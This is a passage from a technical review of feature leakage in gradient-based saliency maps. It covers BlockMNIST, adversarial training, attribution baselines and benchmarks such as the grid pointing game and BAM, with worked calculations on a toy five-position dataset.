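Shah and colleagues used a perturbation budget of 0.35 in their experiments, and the published weights are robust to perturbations of that size. An adversarially trained MLP with 10,000 hidden units classified every unperturbed test input correctly, and its gradient was clearly larger on the signal coordinate than on the other nine. In a wider network with 50,000 hidden units, the units whose incoming weights pointed along a single coordinate had large outgoing weights, and most of the biases were negative. These results support the general form of the solution but don't test the exact numbers.

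The table also suggests that a little adversarial training may not be enough. Below a budget of about 0.17, the shared units still have a larger margin than the separate ones, so a max-margin argument gives no reason to expect the leak to disappear. The comparison covers only these two designs, and some mixture of them could have a larger margin than either. One could easily test this by training the same MLP at a series of budgets and checking when the gradient at the four empty positions falls to near zero.

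### Robustness away from the data

Srinivas and colleagues offer a more general explanation, intended for photographs as well. They start from the idea that images of a given kind lie on a curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values. A small change to an image can move it along the surface, for example by slanting a digit slightly more, or off the surface, for example by adding random specks. The directions along the surface at an image make up the tangent space there.

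Let $P_x$ be the projection onto the tangent space at $x$. Any noise vector $u$ then has an off-manifold part, $u_{\text{off}} = u - P_x u$. Srinivas and colleagues call a function off-manifold robust, with constant $\rho_1$, if

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x + u_{\text{off}}) - f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u) - f(x))^2\big]} \le \rho_1 .$$

They call its gradient aligned with the manifold, with constant $\rho_2$, if

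$$\frac{\|\nabla f(x) - P_x \nabla f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2} \le \rho_2 .$$

They prove that the two conditions are equivalent for very weak Gaussian noise, with $\rho_1 = \rho_2$. To do this, they apply the first-order formula from the letter experiment to each kind of noise. If the gradient has length 3 along the surface and length 1 off it, both ratios are $1/(9+1) = 0.1$.

This holds for any differentiable function, trained or not. It lets us restate a question about gradients as one about robustness, but it doesn't explain why training would produce a network with either property.

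Srinivas and colleagues give two arguments for why adversarially trained networks have more specific gradients, though neither is a full proof. The first concerns a training method that adds the squared length of the gradient to the loss as a penalty. This squared length is the sum of an on-manifold part, which measures sensitivity along the surface where the images lie, and an off-manifold part, which measures sensitivity in directions that leave it. The penalty should mostly remove the off-manifold part, because the network can become less sensitive in those directions without raising the loss on the training data, while becoming less sensitive along the surface would make the images harder to tell apart.

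The argument assumes that a network can adjust the two parts independently. In BlockMNIST the null block never varies, so for an image with its digit on top, every change to the bottom half is off-manifold and the penalty should remove the response there. But the same weights may classify digits at the bottom of other images. To remove that response and still classify those digits, the network must use something like the negative biases of the five-position network, so that its response depends on what the bottom half contains.

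The second argument is that a linear model trained with a penalty on the size of its weights ignores any direction that never occurs in the data, because its weights are a combination of the training inputs. This is correct, but all five task-relevant positions occur in the five-position dataset, and a linear model trained on it has the leaking gradient that needs explaining.

### The best possible classifier

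The manifold of images includes backgrounds, which a good explanation should leave out. Srinivas and colleagues therefore use the split introduced earlier, in which a mask separates each image into signal pixels and a distractor that is independent of the label. They call the part of the data corresponding to the signal pixels the signal manifold. In their second theorem, they show that the input gradient of a Bayes-optimal classifier lies on this manifold. A Bayes-optimal classifier is the most accurate one possible and uses the exact probability of every image in every class.

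If the theorem held generally, it would be a strong defence of gradients. The gradients of a network close enough to the ideal would mark only the signal in the input image, and any leakage would be a defect of the network.

The proof begins with Bayes' rule, which gives

$$\nabla \log p(y = i \mid x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid y = i) - \sum_j p(y = j \mid x)\, \nabla \log p(x \mid y = j).$$

The proof assumes that, outside the mask, $\nabla \log p(x \mid y = j)$ is the same vector $d(x)$ for every class $j$. The class probabilities sum to 1, so the distractor part of the gradient is $d(x) - d(x) = 0$.

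The five-position dataset breaks that assumption. Srinivas and colleagues did not try this case, and the calculation that follows is a new one, done by hand. Add independent Gaussian noise with a small standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate, so that the probabilities are defined everywhere. Each class is then an equal mixture of five Gaussian clouds, one for each position of the signal. After the common factors cancel, the logarithm of the odds in favour of class +1 is

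$$L(x) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{5} e^{x_k/\sigma^2} - \log \sum_{k=1}^{5} e^{-x_k/\sigma^2},$$

and its gradient at each of the first five positions is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_k} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\left[\frac{e^{x_k/\sigma^2}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/\sigma^2}} + \frac{e^{-x_k/\sigma^2}}{\sum_i e^{-x_i/\sigma^2}}\right].$$

The first fraction is the probability that the signal is at position $k$ if the label is +1. The second is the probability that it is there if the label is −1. For the input $(0, 0, 1, 0, 0)$ and small $\sigma$, the first fraction is almost 1 at the third position and almost 0 at the others. The second is almost 0 at the third position and almost exactly ¼ at each of the other four. The gradient therefore tends to the ratio

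$$\tfrac14 : \tfrac14 : 1 : \tfrac14 : \tfrac14,$$

with zeros at the five noise positions. The gradient of the log-probability used in the theorem is a multiple of this one, so the ratios are the same.

The quarters make sense. If the true label were −1, there would have to be a −1 hidden by noise, more likely at one of the four empty positions than at the one showing a clear +1. Each empty position therefore provides some evidence against the label −1, and raising its value strengthens that evidence.

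The mask in this dataset satisfies the definition, since the noise at the empty positions has the same distribution for both labels. The proof fails where it infers a shared $d(x)$ from that fact. At an empty position, the gradient of $\log p(x \mid y=+1)$ is close to zero, but the gradient of $\log p(x \mid y=-1)$ is about $-1/(4\sigma^2)$, because a −1 could have been there. If the signal were always in the same place, the two gradients would be equal and the proof would work. The theorem thus fails when the signal moves, which is the situation that feature leakage is about.

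A single noisy input gives a less specific map than the noise-free one. Suppose $\sigma = 0.1$ and the four empty positions hold 0.12, 0.03, −0.02 and −0.11. The position with −0.11 is by far the most likely place for a hidden −1, so it receives over 99.9% of the second fraction. The map then has two spots of almost equal brightness, with the signal only slightly brighter than this empty position. Averaging the gradient over many noisy copies again gives each empty position a quarter of the second fraction.

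As $\sigma$ shrinks, the Bayes-optimal classifier becomes as robust as any can be on this dataset, but its gradient still marks an empty position. Its decision comes to depend only on the sum of the largest and smallest of the five values. For a +1 example with budget $\epsilon$, that sum is at least $(1 - \epsilon) - \epsilon = 1 - 2\epsilon$, which is positive for every budget below 0.5. The specific gradients of adversarially trained MLPs must therefore depend partly on which robust function training finds.

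The result is weaker evidence about BlockMNIST. In the five-position dataset, the nearest input with the opposite label has its signal in a different place. But redrawing a BlockMNIST zero as a one in the same block probably changes the image less than erasing it and drawing a one in the other block. If so, a Bayes-optimal classifier would depend mostly on the digit's own block, much as the theorem predicts.

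### Measuring robustness on photographs

Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 using several methods that make a network more robust: adversarial training, penalising the size of the gradient, penalising changes in the output under random noise, and training on noisy images. They also used existing robust networks for ImageNet and trained others on ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels.

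To estimate the tangent space at each CIFAR-10 image, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short code (here 128 numbers) and reconstructs it. They treated directions in which the reconstruction can change as on-manifold. They then perturbed images in on-manifold and off-manifold directions and measured how far the classifier's outputs moved.

Standard and weakly regularised networks were more sensitive to changes off the manifold than along it. As robust training became stronger, off-manifold sensitivity fell while on-manifold sensitivity stayed about the same. With still stronger training, on-manifold sensitivity also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply. This pattern matches the prediction from the argument about the gradient penalty, and it held for the different training methods.

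These curves don't show that most of a robust network's gradient lies on the manifold. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and the autoencoder's manifold has 128 dimensions, which leaves 2,944 off-manifold directions. If the two kinds of perturbation have equal length, as the description of the experiment suggests, each measures the network's sensitivity to an average direction of its kind. Equal sensitivity would then mean that the off-manifold part of the squared gradient is 2,944/128 = 23 times as large as the on-manifold part. A network can therefore be well past the point where the curves cross and still fall far short of the alignment definition.

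Srinivas and colleagues also tested whether gradients look like images by comparing the classifier's gradient with the score, $\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y)$, which shows how to change an image to make it more typical of the data. They estimated the score with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and measured its similarity to the gradient with LPIPS. LPIPS compares how a trained AlexNet responds to two pictures, and it agrees well with human judgements.

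Similarity rose with the strength of robust training, reached a peak and then fell. Srinivas and colleagues divide the range into weak robustness, where networks are accurate but still sensitive off the manifold, "Bayes-aligned" robustness around the peak, and excessive robustness, where networks no longer respond enough to real differences between images. On this account, more adversarial training isn't always better for explanations. Shah and colleagues, however, found that DiffROAR kept rising with the budget. The two studies measured different things and may have covered different ranges.

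The score is a doubtful standard for judging feature leakage. It describes the whole image, including the background, so a gradient could resemble it closely and still mark many pixels unrelated to the label. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they use it as a substitute for the gradient of a Bayes-optimal classifier, which nobody has. Their test with a distracting letter beside the digit bears more directly on leakage.

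*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) also reports this visual effect. It studies attacks that use a face-recognition network's gradients to reconstruct the faces it was trained on. In the adversarially trained networks, those gradients trace the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face. But portraits tend to have eyes and mouths in similar places, so a gradient could show a clear face without being specific to one picture.

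### Feature purification

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, give another account, with a proof that follows training from random weights. In their data each input is a sum of a few features taken from a large dictionary, plus noise:

$$x = \sum_j z_j M_j + \xi .$$

The features $M_j$ are perpendicular directions, and only about $k$ of the $d$ coefficients $z_j$ are nonzero in any input. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the coefficients, with weights $w^*_j$ of similar size.

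Their network has one hidden layer of ReLUs. After standard training, many of its units have incoming weights of roughly the form

$$w \approx \underbrace{M_j}_{\text{one feature}} + \underbrace{\frac{k}{d} \sum_{j' \ne j} w^*_{j'} M_{j'}}_{\text{dense mixture}},$$

up to scale and constant factors. The unit has mostly specialised in one feature, but it also carries a trace of all the others, which Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture.

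The first part arises because some units happen to start out slightly better aligned with one feature than with any other, and that advantage grows during training. The mixture builds up later, because each step of gradient descent moves the weights towards whatever correlates with the label on average, and the sum of all the features, weighted by $w^*$, always correlates with it.

Standard training leaves the mixture of feature traces in place because each input contains only a few features, so the mixture hardly responds to it. But a perturbation can add a tiny amount of every feature at once, which makes all the traces respond together. Adversarial training produces such inputs and removes the mixture. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that this makes the network robust, even though the squared length of the change in the weights is a vanishing fraction of the squared length of the weights themselves.

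This differs from feature averaging, where standard training gives each unit an even blend of several features. One reason is that when the noise is strong, adding up all the features no longer classifies the data, so the network needs units that can detect a single feature and ignore faint responses. It doesn't need such units for the data in Theorem 1, because a linear model can classify them.

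Allen-Zhu and Li don't examine saliency maps, but their work fairly clearly implies that every active unit adds its own feature to the gradient, along with a trace of all the others. If each feature had its own place in the image, a standard model's map would be bright at the features present and faintly lit where features appear in other inputs. Purification would remove this faint signal. The signal is closer to the partial leakage suggested by Srinivas and colleagues' letter test than to the fully equal gradients of the five-position network.

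The robust network that adversarial training approximates in this theory also closely resembles the one in Conjecture 1. Each feature has two ReLUs, one for each sign, with a negative bias of about $1/(2\sqrt{k})$ that silences weak responses. However, Allen-Zhu and Li increase the magnitude of this bias on a fixed schedule during standard training, mainly to simplify the proof. Their theorem therefore explains why adversarial training cleans up the weights, but not why it would make the biases negative, which is what matters on the five-position dataset.

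They looked for the same pattern in real networks by training on CIFAR-10 in the standard way and then continuing with adversarial training. In AlexNet and ResNet-34, the direction of most units' weights changed little during adversarial training. The ResNet-34's accuracy under attack rose from 0% to over 42%. Adversarial perturbations for the standard networks looked like noise, while those for the robust networks looked more like parts of images. Since such perturbations follow the input gradient, this agrees with the cleaner saliency maps of robust models.

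### Whether robust maps are more faithful

A map that looks better to a person doesn't necessarily describe the network more accurately. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) compared standard and adversarially trained networks directly in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*. They used a small convolutional network on Fashion MNIST and ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. For each network, they computed plain gradients on 1,000 test images that all their models classified correctly.

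They measured faithfulness with ROAD, without retraining the network. A higher score means the network's accuracy falls faster as its top-ranked pixels are removed. They also measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is higher when a few pixels hold most of the gradient.

| Dataset | Accuracy, standard → robust | Gini index | ROAD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | 89.9% → 79.9% | 0.54 → 0.74 | 0.22 → 0.21 |
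| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% → 80.5% | 0.49 → 0.68 | 0.20 → 0.23 |
| ImageNette | 96.3% → 70.8% | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.13 → 0.13 |

The maps became much sparser on the first two datasets, but the faithfulness scores hardly changed on any dataset. With Integrated Gradients, adversarial training raised the ROAD score on CIFAR-10 (0.42 to 0.49) and ImageNette (0.33 to 0.40) but not on Fashion MNIST. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that adversarially trained models typically score higher, which is fair for Integrated Gradients but overstates the improvement for the plain gradient.

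Adversarial training changed people's opinions of the maps far more than it changed the ROAD scores. Bhusal and colleagues showed plain-gradient maps from Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a five-point scale, agreement that the map made them trust the classification rose from 2.02 for standard models to 3.08 for adversarially trained ones. On the same two datasets, the plain gradient's ROAD score had changed by only −0.01 and +0.03. Some of the students described the maps from adversarially trained models as sharper but incomplete.

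When random noise was added to the image, robust models' maps changed less than those of standard models. Unexpectedly, though, they changed more relative to the change in the logits on all three datasets. Adding a blurring step inside the network during adversarial training reduced this problem and raised the plain gradient's ROAD score on ImageNette from 0.13 to 0.19. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) points out that even a very stable attribution map may point to a misleading region.

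These results seem to conflict with the large gains that Shah and colleagues measured with DiffROAR, perhaps because DiffROAR measures what a new network can learn from the pixels, while ROAD, as used here, measures how removing pixels affects the network that produced the map. A robust network's gradients could rank informative pixels first, and the network could still keep its accuracy when those pixels are removed, because it tolerates changes to its input. ROAD scores from two networks are therefore hard to compare.

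ROAD also gives smoother maps better scores for reasons unrelated to faithfulness, as Song and colleagues showed. A survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), reports that ROAR, ROAD and two other removal tests usually rank attribution methods differently. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, lists some choices that can affect such tests, including how many pixels to remove at a time, what to replace them with, and whether to track the predicted or the correct class. The near-zero changes in the table are thus weak evidence against robust gradients, but they show that a map can be sparser and more convincing without scoring better.

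Bhusal and colleagues did not test for feature leakage, which would require knowing where the signal is. The clearest evidence on leakage in favour of adversarial training is still the BlockMNIST maps and the five-position experiment, both of which use very simple images.

### The costs of adversarial training

Standard and robust models are equally accurate on BlockMNIST, but adversarial training lowers accuracy on harder images. In Bhusal and colleagues' experiments, it lowered accuracy by about 10 points on Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 and by over 25 on ImageNette. The ImageNette drop is surprisingly large for perturbations of at most 1/255 per pixel, and better tuning might reduce it. The accuracy of Allen-Zhu and Li's ResNet-34 fell from over 80% to just over 65%.

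The other drawback, which applies even when accuracy doesn't suffer, is that adversarial training produces a different network, whose saliency maps don't explain the original. Suppose the owner of the boat classifier finds its maps unreadable, trains a robust version and sees a clean outline of the hull. The original may still rely on the water, which the robust version might have stopped using because small perturbations could disturb that clue.

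Feature purification doesn't get around this problem, even though the weights of the two networks can stay very similar when adversarial training starts from the standard model. The small part that changes is the part that made the standard model respond to so many features at once. A map from the purified network leaves that response out, so the owner can't use the map to check whether the original network has it.

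## Do other attribution methods separate the two better?

Unlike adversarial training, changing the attribution method doesn't alter the network, and it takes much less compute. Shah and colleagues tried five alternatives to the plain gradient on BlockMNIST: Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad at three noise levels, and occlusion with patches of 5 and 10 pixels.

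None of the five solved the problem:

| Training | MLP | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, on BlockMNIST | All five mark both blocks | All five mark the null block, and LRP sometimes marks nothing else |
| Standard, on BlockMNIST-Top (digit always on top) | All five mark only the digit | Four mark only the digit; LRP also marks the null block |
| Adversarial, on BlockMNIST | All five mark only the digit | Four mark only the digit; LRP is the exception |

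Other attribution methods show the same pattern as plain gradients, except for LRP on the ResNet18. But this evidence comes from comparing example maps by eye. Shah and colleagues counted top-ranked pixels in the null block only for the plain gradient, so it's unknown whether a method such as Integrated Gradients leaks less than the plain gradient does.

The exceptions for LRP appear only in the figure captions, and they aren't clear cases of feature leakage. On BlockMNIST-Top, LRP marked the lower half of the image even though it never holds a digit, so there was nothing to leak into it.

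The cause may be LRP itself. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) points out that two networks computing the same function can have very different LRP maps, and that LRP can give high values to pixels with no influence on the output. ResNets also contain a rescaling step called batch normalisation, which complicates LRP because there are several ways to pass relevance back through it. This could explain why the problem appears in the ResNet18 but not in the MLP, though nobody seems to have checked.

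Occlusion is the most informative of the five methods because it doesn't use derivatives. It also marks the null block, so differentiation alone can't explain the marks. Occlusion's marks could still come partly from the covering, since the network was never trained on squares with a piece missing.

### Five positions with a zero baseline

On the five-position dataset, some of these methods find the signal. For the input $(0,0,1,0,0)$ followed by five more zeros, the plain gradient of the theorem's two-unit max-margin network is 0.102 at each of the first five positions.

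Gradient times input multiplies the gradients at the four empty positions by zero, which leaves 0.102 at the third position and zero elsewhere. Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline also marks only the third position. Along the path from zero to the input, $x_3$ rises from 0 to 1 while the other inputs stay at 0. Both units are on throughout, so the derivative is 0.204 and the attribution is $1 \times 0.204$, which is the whole score. Occlusion gives the same answer, because replacing a zero with a zero doesn't change the score.

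SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation don't multiply by the input, and they leak as badly as the plain gradient. A little noise switches on the network's negative unit about half the time, so SmoothGrad gives roughly 0.153 at all five positions. Guided backpropagation discards that unit's contribution and gives 0.102 at all five.

The first three methods look much better here, but their correct answer came from the zeros in the input, as in the two-coordinate example. The network treats all five positions alike.

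### Adding 1 to every input

To see how fragile this is, add 1 to every coordinate of every example. The input above becomes $(1,1,2,1,1)$, followed by five ones. The network's outputs stay the same if the biases absorb the change. The positive unit's bias falls from $1/\sqrt{12}$ to $-4/\sqrt{12}$, and the negative unit's bias rises from $1/\sqrt{12}$ to $6/\sqrt{12}$. For this input, the positive unit then receives

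$$\frac{1+1+2+1+1}{\sqrt{12}} - \frac{4}{\sqrt{12}} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{12}},$$

and the negative unit receives zero, exactly as before. Only the zero point of the measuring scale has changed.

The table shows the size of the attribution, calculated by hand, at the signal and then at each of the four empty positions. Methods that need a baseline use zero.

| Method | Original data, signal +1 | Shifted data, signal +1 | Shifted data, signal −1 |
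|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.102 and 0.102 | 0.102 and 0.102 | 0.102 and 0.102 |
| Gradient times input | 0.102 and 0 | 0.204 and 0.102 | 0 and 0.102 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.204 and 0 | 0.272 and 0.136 | 0 and 0.102 |
| Occlusion | 0.204 and 0 | 0.408 and 0.204 | 0 and 0.102 |

For a signal of +1, the last three methods now mark every position, with the signal's position only twice as strong as the others. They do even worse for a signal of −1, because adding 1 turns it into 0 and they mark only the four positions without the signal. The version of LRP defined earlier follows the same pattern.

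Completeness, the property that attributions add up to the change in score, doesn't prevent this. For the signal of +1, the Integrated Gradients attributions add up to $0.272 + 4 \times 0.136 = 0.816$, which is exactly the difference between the score of the input, 0.204, and the score of the all-zero baseline, −0.612. But on the original scale, the baseline now has −1 at every position, which no example in the dataset does.

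Moving the baseline to 1 restores the original values for Integrated Gradients and occlusion. It also restores them for gradient times input if one subtracts the baseline from the input before multiplying.

Kindermans and colleagues had earlier tested attribution methods for a property they called input invariance. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, report that the plain gradient has this property and that other methods generally don't. In the example here, though, this only means that the gradient leaks equally before and after the shift.

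### What a baseline has to contain

Methods of this kind explain the difference between an input and a baseline. They can leave an empty position out of the explanation only if the baseline contains the value that empty positions normally have. In the original five-position data that value is zero, and anyone who knows how the data was made can supply it.

No single colour in a photograph means "no boat here". Many image pipelines subtract the average colour before training, so zero stands for a dull grey instead of black. With zero as the baseline, a grey hull could be as invisible in the map as the black ball in Smilkov and colleagues' example. Bright water where other photographs show a boat would differ from the baseline and could be highlighted.

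The lines in BlockMNIST's null block have the same effect. If that block were plain black and black were coded as zero, gradient times input would assign it zero attribution, as would Integrated Gradients with a black baseline, however strongly the network responded to that half of the image. Because the block contains a drawn square, the square's pixels differ from the baseline, and the network's response to them appears in the attribution map.

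This can happen without affecting any prediction. Suppose a network adds up a score for each half of the image and predicts "1" when the total is positive. A one contributes +3, a zero contributes −3, a black half contributes nothing, and the null block always contributes +2. A bias of −2 cancels the null block's contribution, so the final score is +3 for a one and −3 for a zero.

For an image of a one, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline assigns 3 to the digit and 2 to the null block. The square in the null block does add 2 to the score compared with black pixels, but it adds the same amount in every image, so it can't help the network tell a zero from a one. Blacking out the null block changes the two scores to +1 and −5, which doesn't change either prediction, as in Shah and colleagues' trained networks.

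One could choose a baseline with the null block in both halves. The input and the baseline would then match everywhere in the null block, so the map would be dark there for any network, including one that relied on the null block. The map would look right, but it would not be evidence that the network ignores the null block.

### Grids of photographs

Other researchers have built test images in which they know, at least roughly, where the evidence is, but not all of these tests can detect feature leakage. The simplest version of *XAI-TRIS*, the benchmark of T and L shapes described earlier, can't detect it because the shapes never move and both corners are informative in every image.

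Rao and colleagues used a harder test called the grid pointing game. It joins four ImageNet photographs of different classes into a 2 × 2 grid. The network must have classified each photograph on its own with at least 99% confidence. The attribution method then explains one of the four classes. If $A^+(p)$ is the positive attribution at pixel $p$, the score for the correct photograph $x_i$ is

$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in x_i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} \sum_{p \in x_j} A^+(p)} .$$

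A map that marks only the correct photograph scores 1, and an even map scores 0.25.

They computed 2,000 maps per method for each network. In their main comparison, on the convolutional networks VGG19 and ResNet152, most gradient-based methods did poorly at the level of input pixels. Positive attribution from plain gradients, guided backpropagation, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients was nearly as likely to fall outside the correct photograph as inside it. LRP did much better with suitable settings, but it too localised poorly when the settings only weakly favoured positive contributions.

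Feature leakage could produce these low scores. An ImageNet object can be almost anywhere in the frame, so a leaking map would spread over the whole grid. Random noise would have the same effect. The other photographs in the grid may also influence the class score. In one grid, two dog breeds shared enough low-level features that each affected the other's class score, so a map that marked both was arguably right. The grid test can't distinguish these three explanations.

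A further experiment suggests that noise is a large part of the problem, at least in VGG19. Rao and colleagues blurred the signed Integrated Gradients map with a 257-pixel-wide filter, on grids 448 pixels across, and its score rose above that of Grad-CAM on the last convolutional layer. Blurring lets neighbouring positive and negative values cancel, so much of the attribution in the wrong photographs must have been fluctuating around zero. Blurring would not help on the shifted five-position data, because the false marks there all have the same sign.

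### A classifier that can't see the other photographs

To rule out any influence from the other photographs, Rao and colleagues used a version called DiFull, which they had introduced in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022). It passes each photograph separately through the convolutional layers and gives each one its own classifier, so the other three photographs cannot affect the score being explained. The photographs at the top left and bottom right belong to the same class. A method that only detects class-related features will mark both, although only one of them can have affected the score.

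Plain gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients were almost perfect here because, by design, the derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. Grad-CAM marked both copies because it weights each type of feature by its average gradient over the whole picture, which loses the information about which copy mattered. Occlusion did well, but RISE, which hides random parts of the image, gave noisy maps for about half of the grids.

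DiFull therefore detects one way a method can confuse this photograph's evidence with similar evidence elsewhere. But it doesn't detect feature leakage, because leakage requires a network that can respond to both places, and DiFull cuts the connection. So the plain gradient's near-perfect score here is consistent with its marks on BlockMNIST's null block. Rao and colleagues describe a high score as necessary but not sufficient for a good method.

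Their intermediate version, DiPart, lets a classifier respond to the edges of neighbouring photographs. Results were similar, although gradient-based methods did somewhat worse at the input than in later layers. *How to Probe* (2025) still applies the ordinary grid test to ImageNet classifiers, in a study of seven attribution methods including LRP, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM.

### Objects pasted into scenes

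*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) came closer to a leakage test with photographs, though probably unintentionally. Its dataset, BAM, contains 100,000 images, each made by pasting an object such as a dog or a backpack at a random place in a scene such as a bedroom or a bamboo forest. The images cover every combination of ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene. Yang and Kim trained one ResNet50 to classify the object and another to classify the scene.

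The networks learned to use the intended features. Without the objects, the object network's accuracy fell to 9.7%, about the level of guessing. The scene network's accuracy rose from 94.0% to 95.5%, so the objects had slightly hindered it.

In each image given to the scene network, the pasted dog covers a place that shows part of the scene in other images. That place is therefore relevant to the task but shows none of the scene in this image. If the gradient leaked completely, it would be just as large there with the dog as without it.

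Yang and Kim measured something close to this. They counted how often adding a dog to a scene lowered the average attribution over the region the dog covered. A random choice of region gives about 50%. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM did best of the methods tested. So the gradients of a ResNet50 on fairly realistic images respond to what is in a region, and the leakage is not total.

The measure counts only the direction of the change, so a high score doesn't mean that a method separates the two well. If the dog reduced the region's attribution by 1% in every image, the method would get a perfect score even though its maps would still be almost as bright on the dog as on the scene.

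In a second test, Yang and Kim altered the pixels of a dog so that adding it to a scene left the network's outputs almost unchanged. In one example, the outputs changed by 0.2, compared with an overall size of 31.9. Most methods still marked the dog much more strongly than the scene it covered in over 80% of images. Only plain gradients and Grad-CAM mostly avoided this. Yang and Kim attribute the failures to multiplication by the input, since the dog is highly visible even though it has almost no effect, much like the square in the null block. But a method does well on this test if its map stays the same when the dog is added. A linear model's gradient is the same for every image and would pass perfectly, so passing isn't evidence against leakage.

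Plain gradients did poorly on a third measure, the difference between the object's average attribution in the object network and in the scene network. Leakage could be the reason, since the actual object will hardly stand out if the object network's gradient is spread over all the places where objects appear. Noise could again have the same effect. A cleaner test would compare the object's region with the rest of the frame in the object network, once with objects at random places and once with every object in the same place. This would require few changes to BAM's images.

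### When the deciding object depends on the image

In all these datasets, leakage occurs between locations in the image. Kim and colleagues built a dataset where it can also occur between kinds of object. Each 64 × 64 pixel image has up to three white shapes at random positions on a black background: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. They trained small convolutional networks on seven labelling rules and compared ten attribution methods.

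In one of the rules, the small box determines whether the label depends on the large box or the letter. If the small box is present, the label is 1 when the large box is also present and 0 when it isn't. If the small box is absent, the label is 0 for A and 1 for B. In an image with both boxes and a B, the correct explanation is the two boxes, because the letter affects the label only when the small box is absent.

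Kim and colleagues checked that a network had learned its rule by testing it on every combination of shapes. For example, swapping the A for a B while both boxes are present should not change the prediction. As with BlockMNIST, this test verifies the prediction but not the exact score.

Kim and colleagues then measured the overlap between each map and the correct shapes, defined as the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. They counted anything above 0.5 as correct. For rules that depend on one shape, most methods did reasonably well on average, though all of them failed in some cases. Results got worse as images contained more irrelevant shapes, even when the rule stayed the same.

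For rules that depend on several shapes, no method reached 0.5. Some maps marked the irrelevant shape more strongly than the relevant ones, and networks with different rules had similar maps. This is a more serious problem for users than a marked empty corner, because someone looking at a map with the letter and both boxes marked could not tell whether the letter mattered in this image, in other images or not at all.

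For single-shape rules, Kim and colleagues confirmed Shah and colleagues' finding that adversarially trained networks have better gradients. For the more complex rules, the failures persisted in these networks with every method tested. The clean maps of adversarially trained BlockMNIST models may therefore be partly due to the simplicity of the task, in which a single object always determines the label.

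These simulations can detect marks on an object that matters only in other images. They are less suited to finding marks on empty background where an object could have been, because any other stray mark also lowers the overlap score.

### Larger vision models

The networks in these tests are mostly convolutional. Rao and colleagues left vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, to future work.

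*Playing the network backward* (2026) tests attribution methods on a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, and two convolutional networks. It measures how often a map's brightest point falls inside the outline of an object in ImageNet photographs. The results depended on the maps' resolution. LIME and KernelSHAP assign one value to a whole region, so hundreds or thousands of pixels can tie for brightest, and the usual scoring counts a hit if any of them lies on the object. Picking one of the tied pixels at random removed most of those methods' advantage. When every map was averaged over 16 × 16-pixel cells, two variants of LRP scored highest on the transformer.

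A leaking map can still pass, even though the object's position varies in these photographs. On the shifted five-position data with a signal of +1, gradient times input marks four empty positions at half strength, but its maximum is at the right place, so it would score a hit every time. The outline also shows only where the object is, which may not be what the network used.

Training a small vision transformer on BlockMNIST and BlockMNIST-Top would be a more direct test and would take little compute. Transformers usually receive a code for each patch's position, so they could in principle learn separate responses for the two halves. The MLPs could also have done this, but their gradients still leaked.

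## Can leakage be reduced without adversarial training?

Since changing the attribution method doesn't reliably remove leakage, some researchers have changed the network instead. They have penalised its gradients during training, edited its weights afterwards, or fine-tuned it to ignore irrelevant pixels.

### A leakage score

Shah and colleagues counted how many top-ranked pixels fall in BlockMNIST's null block. Yang and colleagues instead measured how much attribution the block receives. They compute Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero, take the Euclidean length of the part of the map inside the null block, and average it over images. If $x_N$ holds the null block's pixels, the score is

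$$M_{\text{leakage}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left\| x_N \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\alpha x_N)}{\partial x_N}\, d\alpha \right\|_2\,\right].$$

A lower score means less attribution in the null block, and zero means none.

The score has no fixed scale. Doubling all of a network's logits doubles the score but doesn't change the predictions or the relative brightness of the map. We therefore can't tell from a score of 2.3 whether the null block would look bright or dark next to the digit, and a repair that shrank every attribution equally would look like a success.

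The formula multiplies by the pixel's value, so if black is zero, only the lines of the square count. A plain gradient map can also be bright at the block's black pixels, where other images have a digit's strokes, but the score misses this. The score also counts any response to the square, even one that leakage didn't cause. Scores for BlockMNIST-Top, where the digit never moves, would show how much of the response is leakage, but none seem to have been published.

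### Smoothing the input density

Yang and colleagues treat a classifier's logits as a rough model of the images themselves, in which $e^{f_i(x)}$ is proportional to the joint density of image $x$ and class $i$. Adding these terms over all classes gives the marginal density, which describes how typical an image is whatever its class. They expect unreliable features to make this density change steeply, so they penalise its gradient during training:

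$$\min_\theta \; L(\theta;\, x, y) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_x \log \sum_i e^{f_i(x)} \right\|_2, \qquad \nabla_x \log \sum_i e^{f_i(x)} = \sum_i p_i(x)\, \nabla_x f_i(x).$$

Here $p_i(x)$ is the network's probability for class $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalised vector is thus the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients.

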